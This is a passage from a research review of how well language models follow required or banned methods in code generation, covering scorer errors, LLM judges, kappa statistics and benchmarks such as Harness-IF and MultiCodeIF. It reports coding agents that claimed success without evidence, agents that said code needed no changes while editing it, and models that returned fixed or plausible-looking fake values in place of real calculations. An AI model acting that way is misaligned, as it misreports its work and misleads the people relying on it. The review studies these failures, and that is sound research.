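A program that checks rules applies them consistently, but the rules themselves can be wrong. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang's study of different ways to write constraints, is unusually open about this. Its scorer made 1,482 checks, using text patterns and some analysis of code structure, and at first reported 73 failures. Six disappeared when Tang corrected a rule that misread the creation of an empty container. A review of the other 67 found 20 more false alarms, caused by five bugs:

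- Patterns for CSS class names, which label parts of a web page for styling, matched too much.
- Keywords in comments counted as code.
- The scorer confused variable names with module names.
- The list of permitted standard library modules was incomplete.
- Some patterns wrongly depended on capital letters.

Using a syntax tree would have avoided the problem with comments and probably the one with variable names, but the list of permitted modules would still have been incomplete.

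After the corrections, 47 failures remained, so more than a third of the original 73 were false alarms. If the corrected count is right, the scorer had wrongly failed only 26 of the 1,435 compliant cases, or 1.8%. When models nearly always comply, false alarms can make up a large share of the reported failures even if the checker is rarely wrong. Five of the remaining 47 are also debatable, because the prompt required both a styling method that needs a separate file and everything in a single file.

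The review was much more likely to lower the failure count than raise it. It covered all 67 reported failures but only 30 of about 1,400 passes, so it had little chance of finding violations the scorer had missed. The paper also describes the reviewers inconsistently, as the author in one place and as four language models in another. A second scorer, by Gemini, produced identical results after the corrections, but if it applied the same corrected rules, its agreement doesn't show that the rules were right.

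Another error came from the files being scored, not the scoring rules. An earlier analysis found a gap of 33.3 percentage points in compliance between Opus and DeepSeek. Tang then discovered that all 18 files attributed to DeepSeek were identical, although they were supposed to solve different tasks, and attributed this to a fault in the platform that ran the models. Comparing the files was enough to expose the problem. In valid reruns, DeepSeek's compliance was only about two points higher than Opus's.

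### Language models as judges

A program can't detect some methods by searching for a name. Code can use dynamic programming or a functional style in many different ways, and many proof techniques vary just as much. For these methods, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the answer and decides whether it complies. In NeoCoder, GPT-4 judged whether answers avoided the banned techniques.

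*Harness-IF*, which tests whether coding agents follow project rules, shows how much a benchmark can depend on its judge. Huang and colleagues checked compliance with text patterns, syntax trees, file comparisons, command output, an LLM judge, and a hybrid in which a program checks first and the judge settles unclear cases. The judge, GPT-5.2, decided by majority over three votes and was involved in 86.8% of the 40,104 verdicts. Syntax trees alone settled about 1% of the clear pass or fail verdicts.

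The judge often had to decide whether a rule applied. For example, a rule about how to write tests doesn't apply to a task that needs no tests, so the benchmark leaves such cases out of its scores. When one mistake, such as a missing file, causes several rules to fail, the benchmark counts only the most serious failure.

In an audit of 919 verdicts, people agreed with the automatic scoring 69.0% of the time. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. If two judges each pass 90% of answers at random, for instance, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

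kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The audit's kappa was 0.515, so the scoring was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement with people. This kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 36% agreement. Huang and colleagues treat the audit as qualified evidence. It tested an earlier version of the scoring that used five votes instead of three, and they no longer have the raw labels or a record of how they chose the sample.

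The judge, GPT-5.2, also agreed poorly with a possible replacement, Claude Opus 4.7. Huang and colleagues had Claude reassess 200 of GPT-5.2's verdicts. In 84 cases, at least one model gave no usable verdict, for example because it judged that the rule did not apply. In the other 116, the two models agreed 62.1% of the time, not far below the 69.0% in the human audit. But chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement here, so kappa was only 0.163.

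Changing the judge shifted individual agents' pass rates by between −40 and +33 percentage points. Some of this is noise, since each agent had only about ten verdicts. Still, the best and worst of the 12 models in the main results were only 13.7 points apart. A compliance rate from an LLM judge is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Comparing models under the same judge is safer, but only if the judge makes similar mistakes on all of them.

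### Models' own statements of compliance

Instead of building a checker, a user may ask the model whether it used the required method, or rely on its closing summary. There is limited evidence on such statements, and most of it concerns claims about something other than the method.

In the last of the three stages in Tang's study, a model checked the generated code against the constraints. It was more lenient than the rule-based scorer in 29 cases and stricter in 11. It put overall compliance at 96.3%, compared with the scorer's 95.0%. Tang concluded that models overestimate compliance.

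But this comparison seems to predate the corrections to the scorer. The 95.0% is close to the rate that the original count of 73 failures gives, whereas the corrected count of 47 gives 96.8%, slightly above the auditor's estimate. Some of the auditor's lenient verdicts may therefore have been right. The auditor was also a separate stage that reviewed finished code, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about a model's statements on its own work.

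*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri et al., 2026) compared what coding agents said with what they did. A simulated user asked Codex and Claude Code ten times in a row to refactor code that was already clean, that is, to improve its structure without changing what it does. A keyword detector identified replies in which the agent declined, called the code good enough or asked for a more concrete goal.

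On 50 short algorithm programs, agents also edited the code in 4.0% of the identified turns for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, 16.0% for GPT-5.4, 24.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On ten larger pieces of student coursework, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 71.7%.

These rates may overstate how often the agents contradicted themselves. Jiang and colleagues tested their detector by checking whether the turns it identified contained no edits. Its precision was 0.72, so 28% of those turns, or about 167, did contain edits. But the study also counts turns with both stopping language and edits as contradictions, so the same turns are treated as detector errors in one calculation and as agent inconsistencies in another. They could include turns in which an agent makes a small edit and then writes that the code needs no further changes, which is not a contradiction. Someone would need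 to read the turns to tell these cases apart.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents on repair tasks, adding obstacles to the environment so that the agents could not finish without outside help. Some agents claimed success without evidence for it in the logs. When agents asked for help, they reliably named the obstacle but often left out what they had already done and whether they had verified it.

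These studies give reasons to check a model's claim that it used the required method, but none of them measured how often such claims are false.

### How many runs are enough

Even a perfect checker can give false confidence if it checks only a few answers. Tang tested eight additional prohibitions, such as not using Python's logging module, with nine runs for each. The scorer found no failures for seven of the eight prohibitions.

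If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model follows the rule in all nine runs, the upper bound on how often it breaks the rule is about 28%. A model that breaks the rule that often has about a 5% chance of passing nine runs in a row.

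| Runs with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For large numbers of runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

Nine runs can still be informative when a model fails consistently. The model broke the eighth prohibition, which banned the urllib library, in all nine runs. The same reasoning puts its true failure rate for that prohibition at 72% or more.

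By the same calculation, the review of Tang's scorer could establish little about missed violations. Even if all 30 passes it examined were correct, as many as 9.5% of all passes could have been wrong. Out of about 1,400 passes, that would be more than 130 missed violations, nearly three times the 47 failures in the corrected count. The true number may well be close to zero.

These bounds apply only to the kind of runs in the sample. Tang's nine runs for each prohibition used the same model and the same task, with three versions of the prompt and three runs of each, so they give little evidence about whether the model would follow the prohibition in another program. The bounds also assume that each run provides new information. The 18 identical files from the faulty platform, for example, count as one observation.

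## Compliance with required functions, libraries and algorithms

How often a model uses a required method depends partly on what kind of method it is. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, compared different kinds with MultiCodeIF, a benchmark of 2,021 programming tasks in 14 languages. It has 27 types of constraint in nine categories. Several categories concern matters such as naming or readability, but three contain most of the method constraints:

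| Category | Examples | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Use Python; use a lambda expression; call string.len(); use the pandas library; use the Flask framework | A program, except for frameworks |
| Data structure | Use a binary search tree; keep a list to 100 elements; use a stack's pop() and top() | A program |
| Algorithm | Use dynamic programming; run in constant time; use constant memory | An LLM judge |

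To build the tasks, the researchers collected over 1,400 pieces of code from GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share their work. GPT-4-Turbo listed the programming concepts in each piece. Given the code, the concepts, some worked examples and one constraint from a prepared list, it then wrote a new task that included the constraint. The researchers discarded near-duplicates and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 1,526 tasks with one constraint each. For the other 495 tasks, a model rewrote existing ones, adding constraints one at a time, up to a total of four.

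Six models answered each single-constraint task once. Each model's score is the share of its answers that met the constraint, whether or not the program worked, so a program that imports pandas and then crashes could still count as compliant. The study didn't run the tasks without the constraint, so it can't show how much the instruction affected compliance.

### Results by kind of method

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score, meeting 63.0% of the constraints. These are the results for the three categories above:

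| Model | Environment | Data structure | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.8% | 50.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 54.5% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.9% | 55.2% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.7% | 52.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.9% | 44.8% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9% | 41.8% | 42.4% |
| Average | 73.9% | 49.9% | 57.2% |

(The averages in the paper's text are slightly lower, at 73.6%, 49.3% and 54.7%.)

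All six models did best on environment constraints, but the paper gives results only by category, with no separate rate for required functions or libraries. The environment category also includes instructions such as "use Python", which models presumably follow almost every time, so the rate for libraries alone could be well below 74%.

The low scores for data structures are surprising, and the checks may be partly responsible. A checker that analyzes the code without running it often can't determine whether a list exceeds 100 elements, because that depends on what happens when the program runs. A check for a binary search tree has to detect one that the model wrote itself, possibly under another name. GPT-4o met 54.5% of the data structure constraints when given one at a time, but 92.4% of the constraints in *CIFE*, where each task had about seven. The two benchmarks differ too much for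 a direct comparison, but the large gap is a reason not to treat 54.5% as GPT-4o's general rate of using a required data structure.

### Why algorithms are harder to pin down than libraries

A program normally has to import a library by its fixed name to use it, so the model has an exact name to write and the checker has an exact name to look for. An algorithm often has no fixed name that must appear in the code.

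Dynamic programming, for example, solves a problem by solving smaller versions of it and storing the results, so that the program never solves the same one twice. Suppose a prompt asks for dynamic programming to count the paths from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner, moving only right or down. A model could return this:

```python
def count_paths(rows, cols):
    """Count grid paths using dynamic programming."""
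    if rows == 1 or cols == 1:
        return 1
    return count_paths(rows - 1, cols) + count_paths(rows, cols - 1)
```

The description gives dynamic programming as the method, but the function uses plain recursion. It stores no results, so it solves the same small grids repeatedly. For a 15-by-15 grid, it makes 80,233,199 calls, although there are fewer than 225 different grids to solve. Adding Python's functools.cache would make it store each result, which is a form of dynamic programming. Both versions return the same answers and finish almost instantly on small grids.

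A time limit can mislead as a test of which algorithm a program uses. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) gave model-written Fibonacci programs one second to calculate the result for n = 36. They found that 407 of the 443 plain recursive programs (92%) passed, compared with only 133 of the 265 recursive programs that stored their results (50%). Storing results makes this calculation far faster, so many of the failures probably had a cause other than the algorithm's speed.

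Even when a model uses the requested algorithm, the checker may label it with a different name. Narula and colleagues asked three commercial models for specific algorithms in 120 runs, and all 120 programs passed their tests. Their syntax-tree classifier gave only 73 (60.8%) the exact label requested. The number rose to 118 (98.3%) when the researchers also accepted equivalent labels, such as "bottom-up tabulation" (filling in a table from the smallest cases upwards) for dynamic programming.

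In the other two programs, GPT-5 did substitute another method. It was told to use Morris traversal, which visits every node of a tree without recursion or a stack by temporarily changing the links between nodes. GPT-5 used a stack instead. The researchers suggest that Morris traversal is at the limit of what GPT-5 can write, which is plausible, but two cases are little evidence.

### Named algorithms in harder problems

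Those 120 runs used textbook algorithms. Compliance was much lower in *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026), which used problems from programming contests. Jangra and Muresan picked problems that people had solved in two different ways, then asked three open-weight models to follow one approach or the other. A typical prompt named a greedy approach (one that takes the best-looking option at each step), running totals and a particular kind of list, and included the instruction to follow "exactly this approach".

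When the prompt named the approach that the model already tended to use, the share of solutions that matched it rose from 91.5% to 93.8%. When the prompt named the other approach, the share rose from 15.4% to 34.7%, so about two-thirds of the solutions still didn't match. In the log-odds model described earlier, the second increase is a shift of about 1.1, far smaller than the 6 in the illustration.

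Part of the shortfall may come from the labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled each program's approach from a fixed list, and about 6% of the solutions did not match the named approach even when it was the model's usual one. Jangra and Muresan cite an earlier study in which people also had difficulty judging whether two programs used the same algorithm. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.25 as the programs' text became less similar. Phi-4, one of the three models tested, may also have been unable to make some of the named approaches work, since fewer than a third of its programs passed all the tests even when the prompt named no approach.

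Such substitutions can undermine research as well as software. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026), one model proposes ideas for algorithms and others write programs to implement them. The programs sometimes implement a different idea. The researchers saw this less often with GPT-5.5 than with smaller open-weight models such as MiniMax-M2.5. If nobody notices, the system may reject a good idea because a program that never tried it performed poorly. A model therefore reads each program and records whether it follows the assigned idea ("yes", "partial" or "no"), regardless of how well the program performs.

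### Several requirements at once

The MultiCodeIF abstract reports that success fell from 54.5% with one constraint to 18.8% with several. Both figures are GPT-4o's results on data structure tasks, and "several" here means four. Judging by the percentages, there were 165 tasks at each level, so 18.8% is 31 answers.

When given four constraints, GPT-4o met 42.4% of the individual constraints. If it had met each one independently, 3.2% of answers (0.424⁴) would have met all four. The actual figure was almost six times higher.

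| Constraints | Met individually | All met | All met if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 35.2% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 47.7% | 26.1% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 42.4% | 18.8% | 3.2% |

GPT-4o's rate of meeting each constraint fell by 12.1 percentage points as the number of constraints rose from one to four. But, as with NeoCoder's accumulated bans, the share of answers meeting every constraint would have fallen steeply even if that rate had stayed at its single-constraint level of 54.5%. If the constraints were met independently, only 8.8% of answers would then have met all four, which is less than half the actual share.

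The successes must therefore have clustered in the same answers. Answers that failed with four constraints met only about 1.2 of them on average. This clustering may have occurred because some tasks were easier than others. A faulty checker could also produce it, since one that doesn't recognize a model's hand-written stack may also miss the operations on it. The later constraints may also have been harder than the first, so the 12-point fall isn't necessarily due to the number of constraints.

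In the same study, models improved considerably when told which constraint they had broken and asked to try again.

### Scoring correctness and constraints together

*CIFE* has 1,000 Python tasks, some from real chats with language models and the rest from existing benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini identified the constraints already in each task and proposed new ones, which people and models then filtered. The constraints include using Python's collections module and limiting the running time, but many are about error handling, security or output rather than method.

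The benchmark reports three rates: the share of individual constraints met, the share of answers that meet every constraint, and the share that meet every constraint and are completely correct. GPT-4o-mini judged both compliance and correctness by reading the code, without running tests.

| Model | Constraints met | All met | All met and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
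| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| Llama 70B | 90.4% | 58.6% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 79.4% | 35.8% | 17.2% |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% |

The combined score shows that a compliant program may not work. Of the GPT-4o answers that met every constraint, 27% were not completely correct, compared with 14% for o3-mini. But the score can't show how often models used a different method. A program that works but doesn't use the required library gets zero, as does one that doesn't work, and the main results don't give the share of correct answers separately.

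Constraints on security and efficiency were the hardest to follow. In one example, the prompt asked for a registration page built with the web framework FastAPI. It also asked for parameterized queries, checks on the user's input, and passwords stored as bcrypt hashes, which are scrambled versions that are hard to reverse. The model used FastAPI and parameterized queries but stored the passwords as plain text, which someone who registered successfully would not notice.

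### Newer models

The models tested in MultiCodeIF and *CIFE* date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores no longer show what the best models can do. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on the Python tasks from two other 2025 benchmarks, CodeIF and IFEvalCode. An LLM judge scored the answers.

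| Model | IFEvalCode: individual | IFEvalCode: all met | CodeIF: individual | CodeIF: all met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 85.7% | 94.6% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.7% | 82.9% | 87.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.5% | 79.5% | 92.8% | 55.8% |

Each of the three models except Gemini 3 Pro met a similar share of the individual instructions on IFEvalCode and CodeIF. But all three met every instruction in a task much less often on CodeIF, which the researchers attribute to CodeIF having more instructions per task.

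They also built IFCodeBench, a benchmark of 530 problems checked by people. Its instructions are closer to the method constraints in this report. Some require or ban a library, a built-in function, a data structure or recursion, and others set rules for names and comments. Automated checks use the syntax tree to test whether the code complies. GPT-5.2 met all the instructions in 96.5% of answers when given one to three, and in 76.8% when given seven or more. The share of its programs that passed the functional tests also fell, from 95.8% to 87.2%, so a long list of instructions also seems to make a program less likely to work.

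This comparison may understate the effect of adding instructions. During construction, the software kept adding instructions to a problem until a small model failed to solve it. The small model could therefore usually still solve a seven-instruction problem when it had only six, which suggests that the problem was fairly easy to begin with.

As with MultiCodeIF, full compliance was more common than independent failures would predict, though the difference was smaller:

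| Benchmark and model | Constraints | Met individually | All met | All met if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFE*, GPT-4o | About 7 | 92.4% | 65.6% | 57.6% |
| *CIFE*, o3-mini | About 7 | 96.7% | 84.0% | 79.1% |
| IFCodeBench, GPT-5.2 | 7 or more | 94.5% | 76.8% | 67.5% or less |
| IFCodeBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 or more | 95.4% | 79.2% | 72.0% or less |

(The last column assumes seven constraints in every task.)

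Scores are lower again for coding agents with long lists of project rules. In *Harness-IF*, Huang and colleagues gave agents 25 to 35 rules per task, of which 10 to 27 could affect the score. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, followed 85.9% of the rules that applied, and the worst, StepFun-3.5, followed 72.1%. If its failures were independent, Claude Opus 4.7 would follow all ten rules in a set of ten only 22% of the time. But these rules also cover workflow and the wording of replies, and the LLM judge that gave most of the verdicts was not very reliable.

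### Meeting the form of a requirement

High scores on checks of code structure can include empty compliance. One task in the data that Huang, Chen and colleagues generated is to check whether the letters of a word can form a palindrome, subject to eight instructions, one of which requires a global variable named palindrome_check_enabled. The reference solution sets this variable to True, checks once that it is still True, and never changes it, so the solution satisfies the instruction but the variable has no useful effect.

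Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, found a much larger gap between form and substance. They asked three inexpensive models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) to write Java methods for 992 mathematical problems from the website Project Euler. The prompt specified the exact form of each method and told the models to calculate answers rather than insert known ones, and to keep their first attempt without checking it.

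All 7,593 resulting methods had the required form. But according to the researchers' analysis of the code, 2,913 of them (38.4%) did not calculate the value they returned. Many contained a fixed number. Of 1,843 such numbers, only 92 matched the published answer. In one set of programs, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a function that turned the problem's number into a meaningless but plausible-looking result, and used it for 792 problems, getting none right. Only 317 of the 2,913 methods had a comment identifying the value as a placeholder.

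The 38.4% is probably somewhat too high. In another set of GPT-5.4 mini's programs, 132 answers were correct. The analysis classified 81 of these as real calculations, and 15 were fixed numbers. The other 36 must have come from methods it had classified as never setting an answer, so at least some of those methods seem to have passed the work to real code elsewhere.

Many of the problems are also very hard, and these models may have had no working method to offer. But difficulty wasn't the only factor. By the same analysis, GPT-5.4 mini failed to attempt a calculation in 87.0% of cases when it had to put 100 solutions in one file, and in 41.8% when each solution to the same problems had its own file.

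## Instructions that oppose the model's usual method

A compliance rate combines instructions the model would have met anyway with against-default instructions, which ask for something it would not have done unprompted. Two studies from 2026 separate them. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang's study at Tencent, compared ordinary constraints with ones chosen to oppose the model's habits. *Harness-IF*, from ByteDance, used runs without the instruction being tested to help identify what the model does by default.

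### Tang's 247 pipelines

In Tang's pipeline, one model wrote a design, a second wrote the program from it, and a third checked the program. The 12 tasks were to build web interfaces, server programs and Python tools, each under six constraints. Before running anything, Tang chose two of each task's six constraints as likely to oppose the model's default. For example, one task required the program to parse using only regular expressions (text patterns), without Python's ast module. Another banned asyncio.Queue, a standard way to pass work between parts of a Python program that run at the same time. The other four constraints covered things like the programming language and output format.

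The 252 pipelines covered seven combinations of models and three wordings of the constraints, and 247 of them finished. The programs met 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of those that opposed the models' defaults.

The wording made no detectable difference:

| Wording | Average length | Ordinary constraints met | Against-default constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, such as "[Y]CSS_MODULES" | 122 characters | 99.7% | 91.5% |
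| Short phrases | 154 characters | 99.3% | 89.5% |
| Full sentences | 428 characters | 100% | 90.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall compliance between tags and full sentences ran from −2.6 to +2.1 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely. But the three versions had the same content, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving a reason for the rule, or stating that it takes priority over the usual method, would help.

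In a smaller test, Tang gave the model that wrote the program only the design document, without the original constraints. Anthropic's Opus met 94.4% of the constraints either way. The design document evidently conveyed their content, so the exact wording of an instruction may matter little as long as the model that writes the code receives its content.

### Two styling constraints account for most of the failures

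The individual results suggest that models nearly always followed most of the against-default constraints and nearly always broke two of them. The nine-point gap therefore may not mean that models are somewhat worse at following such constraints in general.

Both required CSS Modules, which keep a web component's styling in a separate file that the component imports. The models usually wrote the styling in the component's code instead.

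| Against-default constraints | Checks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS Modules in the first web task | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| CSS Modules in the second web task | 21 | 19 | 90% |
| All others | 452 | 10 | 2% |

(The last row subtracts the first two from the study's totals.)

Without the two styling constraints, compliance with constraints that oppose a model's default would be about 98%, and most of the gap would disappear. Models generally used regular expressions instead of `ast` when told to.

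The prompt for the first web task also contradicted itself. It required CSS Modules, which need a separate file, but also required the whole program to be in a single file. Tang attributes five failures to this contradiction, but it was present in all 21 runs. The study records no violations of any output-format rule, so the models apparently kept to one file and gave up CSS Modules, as a careful programmer might. The few programs that passed both checks may not have resolved the contradiction either, because a program can import a styling file that doesn't exist.

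It is hard to tell how much the models' habit of writing styles into the component contributed, because doing so is also the easiest way to obey the single-file rule. Tang describes the clash only for the first task, but the second could have had the same problem if its output also had to be a single file. Running both tasks again without that rule would help separate the two explanations.

The failure counts for the first task are inconsistent. Tang lists 17 failures from "default bias" and five from the clash, and assigns each failure to only one category. That makes 22 failures of one constraint in 21 runs. The five may also be among the 17, in which case the total of 47 failures is too high.

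Another discrepancy, which could matter more, is in the number of failures on each task's second against-default constraint. The main table lists 20 in total, but the failure rates by wording (17.1%, 12.3% and 16.9%) imply about 38. If 38 is right, overall compliance with against-default constraints was about 87%, not 90.5%. The failure rates by wording may predate the corrections to the scorer, which removed many false alarms.

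Tang classifies 36 of the 47 failures as default bias, ten as conflicts between constraints, and one as neither. All 36 default-bias failures concern styling because the sorting rule puts every against-default failure outside the web tasks under "conflict". The result therefore doesn't show that default bias is rare elsewhere. Tang counts two violations of the ban on asyncio.Queue as conflicts, for example, but identifies no other constraint that clashes with the ban.

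### Seven bans that held and one that failed

To see whether the pattern extended beyond styling, Tang ran four more tasks with eight new bans, using Opus for every step. Each ban had nine runs, three with each wording:

| Banned | Suggested replacement, if any | Runs that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The logging module | print | 0 of 9 |
| Pydantic's BaseModel, which checks data | Plain dictionaries | 0 of 9 |
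| Asynchronous functions | Ordinary functions | 0 of 9 |
| The pathlib module | os.path | 0 of 9 |
| configparser, json and yaml | Parsing by hand | 0 of 9 |
| Plain dictionaries for storage | Data classes | 0 of 9 |
| f-strings, which insert values into text | Older formatting methods | 0 of 9 |
| The urllib package | A raw socket | 9 of 9 |

(The paper's text at one point counts only six unbroken bans, but its results table shows seven.)

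The urllib package is part of Python's standard library. Its urllib.request module fetches web pages, and its urllib.parse module splits a web address into parts such as the host name and path, without using the network. A raw socket is a basic network connection over which the program has to send the request itself.

In all nine runs, Opus used a socket to fetch the page, as told, but it split the address with urllib.parse. A simplified program of this kind looks like this:

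```python
import socket
from urllib.parse import urlparse

def fetch(url):
    parts = urlparse(url)
    request = "GET {} HTTP/1.0\r\nHost: {}\r\n\r\n".format(
        parts.path or "/", parts.hostname)
    with socket.create_connection((parts.hostname, parts.port or 80)) as conn:
        conn.sendall(request.encode())
        return conn.makefile("rb").read()
```

The second line breaks the ban. Opus could have avoided it with a few ordinary string operations, so the ban was possible to follow.

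Tang calls this partial default bias. The model gave up its usual way of fetching a page but still used its usual way of splitting a URL. Tang also offers another explanation, that a ban on a whole package is broader than it looks. Someone who writes "no urllib, use a raw socket" seems to be talking about network requests, so a model could reasonably conclude that urllib.parse, which makes none, is allowed.

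The second explanation seems more likely. A strong default alone doesn't explain why the other bans held. Python programmers use f-strings constantly, and a program may have dozens of places for one, yet the nine programs that broke the urllib ban contained no f-strings. The suggested replacement also covers only part of what urllib does. A socket can fetch a page but can't split an address, so the prompt gave the model no substitute for urllib.parse.

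The default probably still mattered, since a model with no habit of using urllib.parse would have had little reason to import it. A prompt that says "do not import anything from urllib, including urllib.parse" would test this. If Opus then split the address by hand, the original problem was mainly the scope of the ban. If it still imported the module, the default would better explain the import.

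Opus arguably served the purpose of the ban but violated its wording. In Wilson's complaint about Optional, the model arguably did the opposite. But if the ban was meant to keep the whole package out of a program, Opus's result is still unacceptable.

The seven successful bans are weaker evidence than they seem. Tang did not run the tasks without the bans, so some bans may have ruled out methods that Opus wouldn't have used anyway.

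### Coincidence that looks like obedience

Suppose a project's instruction file tells an agent to run the tests after each change and not to write extra documentation. An agent that always runs the tests and always adds a summary document would follow the first rule and break the second, so it would get an ordinary compliance score of 50% even if it never read the file.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025), an earlier benchmark, tried to avoid this problem by using only instructions that oppose what models learn in training. It has 1,012 questions in English and Chinese, including requests for code without comments and for deliberately wrong answers. The usual conventions were identified by studying training data. Overall scores on the English questions ranged from 30.4% for a small Qwen3 model to 75.7% for OpenAI's o3.

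But scores depended heavily on the kind of instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72.0% on writing code without comments and zero on giving deliberately wrong answers. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the spread is another sign that instructions opposing a model's default differ greatly in difficulty.

Huang and colleagues went further by observing defaults directly. For *Harness-IF*, they ran tasks on nine models with the rule in question withheld and checked whether the agents did what it required anyway. If at least five of the nine agreed, the rule received a label. This method produced labels for 287 of the 642 rules in their library:

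- 170 opposed the default.
- 106 matched it.
- 11 were neutral.

They then defined against-prior accuracy, where "prior" means the default behavior, as the compliance rate on against-default rules alone:

against-prior accuracy = against-default rules followed / against-default rules followed or broken

Each rule counts once for every run in which it applied.

The main experiment had 12 models, 60 programming tasks and three runs of each task per model. All 12 models did worse on the against-default rules than on the full set:

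| Model | All rules | Against-default rules | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Qwen-3.6-Max | 76.7% | 71.7% | 5.1 |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% | 5.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
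| MiniMax-M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 5.9 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

(Some gaps differ slightly from the other columns because of rounding.)

The gap averaged 5.8 points, but its size varied enough between models to change some rankings. For example, GPT-5.5 was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all rules combined but behind it on the against-default ones. These differences between neighboring models are too small to mean much. The evidence for the gap itself is stronger, because it remained positive for every model when Huang and colleagues compared them only on cases where all 12 models had a clear pass or fail.

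### The gap is larger than it looks

The table compares against-default rules with all rules, and "all rules" includes the against-default ones. This makes the gap smaller than the difference between against-default rules and the rest. If *w* is the share of verdicts that concern against-default rules, then:

gap = (1 − *w*) × (rate on other rules − rate on against-default rules)

In the main experiment, 19,449 of the 37,616 verdicts concerned against-default rules, so *w* was about 52%. A gap of 5.8 points therefore means that average compliance was about 12 points lower on against-default rules than on the others, at roughly 72% compared with 84%.

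The same calculation helps to explain why the average gap was larger when Huang and colleagues used only fully automatic checks. It was 13.1 points, more than twice the overall figure, which could seem to reflect badly on the LLM judge involved in most of the verdicts. Only 19% of the automatic verdicts concerned against-default rules, so the rest diluted the comparison much less. The difference between the two kinds of rules was about 16 points under automatic checks, compared with 12 overall, and different rules could account for the remaining discrepancy. The result also shows that the gap does not depend on the judge.

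### What an against-default label leaves open

Against-prior accuracy excludes many, but not all, cases where an agent's behavior matches a rule by coincidence. A rule can be labeled against-default even if some of the nine models did what it required without being told. The measure also doesn't subtract how often agents follow a rule without being told, so it doesn't give the instruction's effect.

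Of the against-default verdicts, 44.1% are based on labels from the withheld-rule runs, 46.5% on earlier judgments about what models usually do, and the origin of the remaining 9.4% is unknown. The average gap was 11.8 points with only the labels from withheld-rule runs, so the less certain labels don't seem to have caused it.

Requiring agreement among seven of the nine models, instead of five, reduced that gap slightly, to 10.2 points. The gap should probably have grown if stronger defaults always caused more failures. The rules that meet the stricter standard may be easier in other ways.

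Five of the nine models were also among the 12 in the main experiment. Huang and colleagues compared these five with the other seven in that experiment. The average gap was 6.1 points for the five and 5.6 for the seven, so the overlap had little visible effect.

A model can fail to do something unprompted for different reasons. It may have a competing habit, such as writing summary documents that the rule forbids. It may simply have no reason to do it. Few agents would end every reply with a ticket number unless told to, but no habit stops them from adding one. Or the task may be difficult, such as keeping a long report under a strict size limit. The withheld-rule test could count all three kinds of rule as opposing the default, but only the first conflicts with a habit of doing something else. The gap therefore shows that agents comply less with rules they wouldn't have followed unprompted,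 but not that habit causes all of the extra failures.

Differences in the mix of rules can also make an instruction's location look important. Agents followed only 54.5% of the rules in the user's message, compared with 73.6–83.1% for rules in other places, such as system prompts and project files. Every rule in the user's message opposed a default, while the other places also had rules that didn't. This difference doesn't explain the whole gap, since the average for against-default rules was 72%. Different rules appeared in different places, though, so some may have been harder to follow.

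### Required and forbidden actions

Huang and colleagues also compared failures to do enough with failures to hold back:

| What the rule does | Verdicts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires an action or sets a minimum | 27,306 | 6,507 | 23.8% |
| Forbids an action or sets a maximum | 8,443 | 1,758 | 20.8% |

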